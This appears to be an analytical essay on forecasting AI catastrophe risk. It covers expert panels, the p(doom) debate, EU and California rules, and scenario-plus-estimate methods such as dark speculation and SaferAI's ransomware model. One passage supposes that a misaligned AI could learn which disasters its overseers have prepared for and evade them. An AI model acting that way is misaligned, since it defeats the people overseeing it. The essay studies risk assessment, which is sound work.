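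The mistake matters for the risk forecasts because the panel thinks faster progress is more dangerous. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress through 2030 is slow and at 5% if it is rapid. If the experts have been underestimating the pace of progress, then by their own reasoning 2% is too low, though it is harder to say by how much. Todd notes that most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, so faster progress in the laboratory doesn't always change the rest of the world as quickly.

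One of the most accurate forecasts Todd found was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario written in 2025. Events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. A scenario can therefore anticipate change as well as a panel's percentages can, though it's easier to tell which scenario was accurate after the events than before them.

### The argument over a 10% chance of extinction

Around the time AIRO launched, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he and his colleagues seriously think AI might wipe out humanity. He put the chance, which people in the industry call p(doom), at more than 10% over the ten years to 2036. That is at least five times the chance the expert panel gave of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050.

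In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) called the post wildly irresponsible, arguing that the public would take a figure from someone with Hubinger's job title as an expert estimate backed by data. Nobody has observed an AI extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepted that AI poses serious risks and that private probabilities can help people compare their beliefs, but he wanted experts to explain how things could go wrong without giving a percentage.

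Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She lists estimates from above 0% (Sam Altman of OpenAI) to above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky), and thinks that averaging many baseless numbers only produces another one. Her claim about averaging goes slightly too far, because in the institute's tournament the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual forecaster's on the questions with known answers, though nobody has shown that this is also true of forecasts about extinction.

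Gold is right that readers can misunderstand such a figure. Shendruk's own article, for example, repeats Hubinger's 10% but changes the deadline from within a decade to 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column from the following week, has the same date in its headline. If Hubinger's risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance by 2036 would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030.

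Warning about AI without giving a number also has drawbacks. If Hubinger had said only that AI poses serious risks, as Gold does, nobody could have told that the two disagree, or seen how far his estimate is from the expert panel's and asked him why. People who work on a technology and believe it may kill everyone also have a strong reason to say how likely they think that is, since most listeners would act differently on a 10% chance than on one in a million. Hubinger presented his figure as a personal belief, but it would have been more useful if he had explained how he reached it, so that other people could check his reasoning.

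### Whether the number distracts people

Shendruk adds that fear of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing and from who profits by it. She cites the AI Incident Database, which has recorded more than 1,600 incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfakes to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) worries about other neglected dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. He writes that the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop paying attention to because they are worrying about something else.

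Neither of them offers evidence that attention to other dangers has fallen, and an experiment on a closely related question found no such effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The experiment did not test numerical forecasts or measure effects on budgets, but it counts against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out.

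Harford's best example is of a different kind of neglect. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but they hadn't thought seriously about what form it would take. Much of it turned out to be in laptops and game consoles, and even a perfect forecast of demand wouldn't have warned them of that. He thinks the company should have thrown away its graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

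This is close to the critics' complaint about quantified risk assessment, since the planners had a figure and missed the change that mattered. But the story doesn't show that the forecast caused the neglect. The company made its money from mainframes, which gave it a strong reason not to imagine a world without them. It could also have hired the writer while still using its graphs. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives policymakers both scenarios and forecasts, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, and it draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's work.

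### Whether governments should act on such forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using these forecasts in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as physicists do, but nobody has such a theory of how AI would kill everyone. The third is personal judgment, and they argue that forecasters have no special knowledge that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a hunch doesn't meet this standard. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

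A regulator applying a single risk limit could regard AI as an emergency or as comfortably tolerable, depending on which forecaster it believed. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly, is at least 5% over five years, or at least half that limit. The expert panel's estimate for 2030 is about a thirtieth of the limit.

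Defenders of forecasting can reply that the limit set on acceptable risk matters as much as the estimate. Societies usually demand a risk far below 10% when millions of lives are at stake. Even the panel's 0.3%, multiplied by a tenth of the world's population, comes to about 2.5 million expected deaths by 2030. A government that accepted any estimate between 0.3% and 10% would therefore have good reason to pay for precautions, and would need a finer estimate only for much more costly measures, such as halting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to favor policies that suit a wide range of estimates supports a similar conclusion.

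The essay's argument also applies to a government that declines to regulate, since such a government is relying on a hunch that the danger is small. The essay therefore makes a stronger case against policies that depend on one particular figure than for ignoring estimates.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung took a middle position in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, such as a rule that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making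 decisions.

Suppose a company accepts that limit of one percentage point and expects 20 groups a year to attempt such an attack with its model. The model can then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Experts would have to judge which test results correspond to that increase, and the company would set its capability threshold there. If it later learned that 200 groups were trying, it would have to make the threshold about ten times stricter. A company with only a capability threshold might never notice that the threshold needed to change.

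This is a good use for a low-confidence estimate, because the company has to write down its assumptions but doesn't base a launch decision on the estimate alone. It doesn't solve the problem of unmodeled failures, because a company can set thresholds only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, such as cyberattacks.

### What the rules require

Three documents set most of the formal requirements. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is for providers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jackson and colleagues say 16 AI developers signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

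| Document | Estimates of risk | Scenarios | Looking for new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Probability and severity of each identified risk, in numbers or words | Required for each identified risk | A structured search, open-ended tests, and monitoring after release |
| SB 53 | No probability required; developers describe and assess capability thresholds | Not required | No open-ended search required, but developers must report serious incidents |
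| Seoul commitments | Optional, as one way of setting thresholds | Not mentioned | A promise to keep investing in risk identification |

The EU code requires a company to search for risks before it estimates their probability. The company must first list possible risks, taking account of incidents and near misses, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. It must then build a risk model on those scenarios (Measure 3.3) before it estimates probability and severity, so a percentage without scenarios wouldn't comply. The company may also describe the risk in words instead of giving a percentage.

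The search for risks could still be shallow, since companies decide how many scenarios are "appropriate". Measure 3.3 requires "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the phrase and that experts disagree on what it means. The code calls for open-ended tests to find unexpected behavior, but these are part of analyzing risks that the company has already identified. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company must normally use measurable tiers. A tester with a vague but serious worry would have to make it measurable, or hope that the company took it into account in some other way.

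The safety margin is a more promising provision. Companies must make their limits strict enough to allow for uncertainty, taking into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company could base the margin on how many serious problems its past assessments missed.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This definition excludes failures that nobody foresaw. Since the law doesn't require a probability estimate, such estimates can't be the reason it excludes them. Legislators wanted a duty they could enforce, and it is hard to penalize a company for missing a risk it could not have foreseen.

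The Seoul commitments and the EU code are both voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission could begin enforcing against them only in August 2026. There is little evidence yet of how much scenario work the code produces.

The code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may draw on joint forecasts with other companies. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission is considering forecasts combined across the industry. Asking companies is sensible because their leaders have a better recent record than superforecasters on the pace of AI. But combining forecasts won't help if they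 all err in the same direction, as most forecasts of AI did over those 18 months.

In a statement published with the safety chapter in 2025, the people who led its drafting wrote that staff at the EU's AI Office constantly had to meet urgent deadlines, and that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They attributed this to too few staff with too much to do, and did not blame risk estimates. Britain's financial regulator had a similar problem before 2008, when work on bank capital rules took up so many of its skilled people. The drafters wanted the AI Office to set up a separate foresight unit, staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on advanced AI.

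## Methods that write scenarios first and attach numbers afterwards

Like the drafters of the EU code, Carpenter and colleagues want a separate team to look for new dangers, but their proposal, which they call dark speculation, would also produce risk estimates. One group writes detailed stories about catastrophes, a second group estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and then both groups repeat the process. If this works, producing numbers wouldn't draw attention away from unmodeled failures, because somebody would have to imagine a new failure before each new estimate.

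Most AI risk work keeps scenarios and estimates apart. According to Touzet and colleagues, structured scenario work in AI safety has mostly focused on safety cases, written arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. A few recent methods try to combine scenarios with estimates. They can be judged by whether they search for new failures, whether they show what they omit, and whether anyone has tested their effect on decisions.

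### A car bomb in Atlanta

Dark speculation draws on an exercise in American terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues quote a scenario from the 2024 exercise in which a car bomb explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The blast scatters radioactive cesium within 200 meters, and the wind carries some of it about 10 kilometers to the northeast. The instructions give the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed. Each insurer then estimates its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and medical care for workers in the area.

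No such attack has happened, so an insurer can't answer by looking up old claims. It has to find out which of the buildings and employers it covers are in the path of the cloud. It may discover that it has sold far too many policies in one district, which is useful to know even if the bomb is very unlikely.

Insurers have to estimate only the losses in the quoted scenario, not its probability, which makes their task much easier. The chance that exactly that kind of bomb goes off at that corner on that Tuesday is practically zero. To give a useful probability, underwriters (the people who assess risks for insurers) would have to decide what wider group of events the story represents. One might choose radioactive bombs in Atlanta, and another radioactive bombs in any American city. Carpenter and colleagues ask how much detail people need in a story to judge its likelihood and severity, but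 they don't settle the question. The exercise is therefore a good precedent for estimating the losses from imagined disasters, but a weak one for estimating their probability.

### How dark speculation works

In each round, an agency writes a story with a specific sequence of events. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses AI to find a toxic compound, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it on New York subway trains during the morning rush. A community of underwriters then estimates the probability of the event over some period and the loss if it happens. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have occurred. The agency combines these estimates into a new total and publishes it with the story.

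Each story moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. If the event later happens, it joins the observed group. To add up the losses, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes occur at random, λ times a year on average. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. A disaster that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year.

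The values of λ and ξ come from the historical record for observed catastrophes and from the underwriters for imagined ones. The table shows an invented example with one observed kind of catastrophe and three imagined kinds.

| Kind of catastrophe | Average frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | once in 10 years | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Imagined in the first story | once in 100 years | $20 billion | $200 million |
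| Imagined in the second story | once in 500 years | $100 billion | $200 million |
| Imagined in the third story | once in 1,000 years | $50 billion | $50 million |

The speculators' total is $650 million a year. An analyst who used only past events would get $200 million. Carpenter and colleagues assume that even an analyst who never speculates will notice some of the imagined dangers. If the analyst notices each with probability π, the average error compared with the speculators' estimate is

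(π − 1) × λ × ξ, added up over the imagined kinds.

With π at 20%, that is −0.8 × $450 million, or −$360 million. The analyst's estimate then averages $290 million, less than half the speculators' estimate.

This result is weak evidence of accuracy because it compares the analyst's total with the speculators' total, not with the correct one. Leaving positive amounts out of a sum always makes the total smaller. Whether the larger total is more accurate depends on the underwriters' estimates. If the figures in the table are correct but the underwriters wrongly expect the second catastrophe once in 100 years, they would calculate a total of $1.45 billion, which is $800 million too high, and the analyst's $290 million would be closer.

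The claimed improvement depends on several assumptions:

- The underwriters' errors about losses cancel out on average.
- The stories describe events that don't overlap, so that nobody counts the same danger twice.
- Catastrophes arrive independently and at a steady rate.
- The writers and the underwriters work independently of each other.
- An analyst who doesn't speculate can't estimate the imagined dangers better than the speculators can.
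- Nobody forgets an event once somebody has imagined it.

The assumption about errors is doubtful, because people asked about many separate possibilities tend to give them too much probability in total. A long series of catastrophe scenarios could have the same effect. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a steady rate is unrealistic, because a newly discovered hacking technique could set off a series of attacks, but they expect their main conclusion to hold even when risks are linked.

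Keeping the scenario writers and underwriters apart is probably the best feature of the design. Someone who has spent weeks writing a scenario about nerve gas may start to think it likely, and an underwriter who didn't help write it can more easily give it a low probability. The separation also protects the search for new failures from a manager who rewards only what can be counted.

Neither the speculators nor the analyst counts catastrophes that nobody has imagined. One that happened once in 200 years and cost $100 billion would add $500 million a year to the table, and the speculators would be missing more than 40% of the true total. Carpenter and colleagues concede in a footnote that speculators may become overconfident and underestimate this remainder, while someone who doesn't speculate might assume that it is very large. The critics' complaint about false confidence therefore applies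 even to a method designed to avoid it. The agency could add a safety margin, as NASA researchers have proposed for spacecraft, but it would have little basis for choosing the size.

AI adds an unusual complication because a misaligned system might find out which disasters its overseers have imagined and prepared for, and then do something else. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the stories private, although fewer people could then correct them.

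Some benefits of writing scenarios don't require a probability. Once somebody has written the subway story, a government can arrange to detect suspicious requests to AI systems and check laboratories for the ingredients. Carpenter and colleagues consider such precautions one of the most important benefits of speculation, but their statistical comparison doesn't include them.

### From a ransomware gang to a yearly total

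The research organization SaferAI developed the six-step approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and has used it to produce numbers. Its report on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine scenarios. The report's most fully documented example is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

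1. The researchers describe the attack. A gang of about ten people, using ransomware supplied by a larger criminal group, breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software. It steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom, hoping for about $100,000 on average.
2. They estimate how many such gangs exist. They start with 700 users of rented ransomware and assume that about 200 of them are gangs of this size. They then assume that 40% of the gangs target companies like this one, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.
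3. They estimate how often each gang attacks. The gang's working hours suggest 150 attempts a year, records of past successes suggest 350, and the income needed to keep a gang going suggests 400. The researchers choose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.
4. They give each step of the attack a probability. For example, the gang has a 60% chance of getting in and then a 50% chance of running its own code. Multiplying the most likely values for all the technical steps gives a 6.4% chance that the gang steals and encrypts the data. About 30% of victims then pay, so 1.9% of attempts earn a ransom.
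5. Nine cybersecurity experts estimate how much AI would change these figures if it could solve hacking problems of increasing difficulty. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. They discuss their answers and then estimate again.
6. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them together with the damage per attack. Many repetitions produce a range for the yearly loss.

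Without AI, ten gangs making 200 attempts each a year would collect about 38 ransoms if 1.9% of attempts earned one. At $100,000 each, the ransoms would total $3.8 million, before adding the victims' costs for lost business and repairs.

Because SaferAI published its working, a reader can find mistakes in it. For instance, when the researchers estimated the number of attempts, they assumed that about 10% of attacks succeed technically, but their own probabilities for the individual steps multiply to only 6.4%. At that lower rate, a gang would need about 630 attempts to collect a ransom every month, not 400. Nobody could have found this discrepancy in a report that only called ransomware a "significant" risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the rise doesn't happen, people know to review the model.

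The method does little to search for new failures, though. SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and technique, then favored combinations that had been common in the past. It dropped those that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking power stations or other critical infrastructure. That exclusion is sensible for today's amateurs, but a sufficiently capable AI model could make such attacks realistic.

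Estimation also took a lot of expert time. Each expert had to provide about 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario, a process that takes weeks or months, so human experts estimated the effect of AI for only that one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI had an AI model play five kinds of security specialist, and one human expert checked the results. This is a small example of how quantification could take time away from writing scenarios, although those experts might not have spent the time imagining new attacks.

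In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected AI to increase the total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. In two of the other scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 seemed to reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were too narrow to include the large losses in the original estimates. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

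### Networks for setting thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a different use of probabilities, which is to calculate whether an AI-enabled threat has passed a limit that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in releasing a model. Their case study is phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access). They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes.

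SaferAI also does its calculations in a Bayesian network, but organizes it around the steps of one attack. The threshold network represents a wider system, including the defenses, and it can show how causes depend on each other. Suppose that an attack works only if an AI model can both write malicious code and hide it, and that each has a 50% chance. If the two were independent, the attack would succeed 25% of the time. But suppose the model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong model manages each step 90% of the time and a weak one 10%. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of both is now

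0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%.

If tests then show that the model is strong, the figure rises to 81%. A developer that had promised to pause at 50% would have to do so.

Jackson and colleagues describe the limits of this approach in their later paper on the workshop. A standard network can't contain loops, so it poorly represents attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly with the number of causes. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts have little data for most of them.

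A network includes only the causes that someone has drawn. Because its diagram shows all of them, a specialist may notice that one is missing. Readers who know less probably won't, judging by the students who overlooked the missing branches of a fault tree.

### Searching by category

Anna Wisakanto and colleagues start with the AI system instead of an attack in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors work through four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. They ask how the system's skill and its incompetence could each cause harm, and how items from different categories could combine. They then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features of the system that could produce them.

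*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* quotes the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If these are 50%, 10% and 2%, the result is 0.1%. Assessors put the result in a broad band of odds and combine that band with the severity of the harm, rated on a ten-level scale. The bands avoid false precision. The formula as quoted covers only misuse, so accidents would need a different version.

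This is the most systematic search of the three AI risk models. An assessor would have to consider what a system with access to a company's payroll might do, even if nobody had reported a payroll accident. The drawback, according to SaferAI's methodology paper, is that the number of scenarios could be overwhelming. With only ten items in each category, there are 10,000 ways to pick one from each. Assessors have to choose among them, and they may well choose the familiar ones. They could also miss a danger that fits none of the categories.

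### What 22 experts left open

Developers of all three AI risk models helped write the workshop paper. It calls the category-based method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is a co-author, so this praise deserves some caution. The paper's long list of weaknesses is more persuasive because developers of the models helped write it.

The experts had no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, where researchers have detailed catalogs of attacks, and for loss of control there are no past cases to start from. An estimate that leaves out some dangers may still show that one precaution prevents more harm than another, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to tell whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.

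Many participants expected the field to need several models instead of one. If the results of models with different structures all support the same precaution, a government can be more confident in that precaution, even if the models' estimates of total damage differ. This helps when the models have different errors, but if they all leave out the same danger, their agreement is no evidence that the danger is small.

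The participants suggested ways to validate a model without waiting for a catastrophe. Modelers can vary each input and see how much the total changes. They can also test one part of a model at a time, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's assumption. These checks are useful for testing what a model contains, but a ransomware model could pass all of them and still omit a kind of attack that its modelers never considered.

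The participants were more hopeful about keeping track of assumptions. Modelers would record the evidence for each assumption and how confident they are in it, then review the assumption when something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model. SaferAI's ransomware scenario shows why this is necessary. It uses the criminal group LockBit as an example, and its notes put the average payment to LockBit's partners at about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the group. The participants didn't agree on how often to update a model and worried that the field had too few resources to keep up.

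Such a record could also list the scenarios that modelers rejected and explain why. SaferAI's decision to exclude amateur attacks on infrastructure would then come up for review whenever AI models improved. The list would help with known omissions, but not with failures that nobody has imagined.

### Many small estimates or one large one

Some participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such poor data. A critic could go further and argue that experts should estimate the outcome directly. If a calculation multiplies ten estimates, and each is typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine (2 to the power √10). Experts would do better if they estimated the outcome directly and were usually within a factor of five.

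That example is somewhat unfair to the ransomware model, because a probability of 80% can't be half the true value. Breaking a problem into parts also helps when the parts are more familiar than the whole. A security engineer may have seen hundreds of break-ins without having any idea how much damage ten particular gangs do in a year. For an AI system escaping human control, however, the steps are about as unfamiliar as the outcome, so a direct estimate may well be no worse, and it also includes routes that nobody has listed.

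Researchers can check the two kinds of estimate against each other. Suppose the same experts give a catastrophe a 2% chance directly, but the pathways they list add up to only 0.5%. They may expect most of the danger to come from pathways outside the list, or their answers may just be inconsistent. Either way, the gap is a reason to ask them what the list is missing. Researchers could also compare the two approaches on ordinary cybercrime, where they would eventually learn roughly how much damage occurred.

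### How the methods compare

| Method | Search for new failures | What it shows about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Dark speculation | Requires a new story in every round | Names an unimagined group but gives no estimate of its size |
| SaferAI's cyber models | Limited, since they favor attacks with a history | List the chosen scenarios and many assumptions, with no allowance for other attacks |
| Bayesian networks for thresholds | None beyond the causes that experts put in | Show every included cause, so a specialist may spot a gap |
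| Probabilistic risk assessment by category | Systematic within four categories | Records assumptions and uncertainty, but can't show a missing category |

Dark speculation and the category-based method are the most promising for finding unmodeled failures, because both make people look for new failures before estimating anything. SaferAI's work is easier to check, and its estimates are useful mainly for finding where experts disagree. A developer could use the first two methods to generate scenarios, then model in detail only the few for which it has reasonable data.

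Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these methods improves decisions. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether dark speculation is useful is to try it. A researcher could ask similar committees to make the same decision about releasing an AI model, randomly assigning each committee to receive scenarios, estimates or both. All the materials would leave out one serious danger, and the researcher would count how many committees asked about it.

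The terrorism insurance exercise may already contain useful evidence. Researchers could check whether insurers that found large potential losses in one district then sold fewer policies there, and whether they began to examine attacks the government hadn't described.
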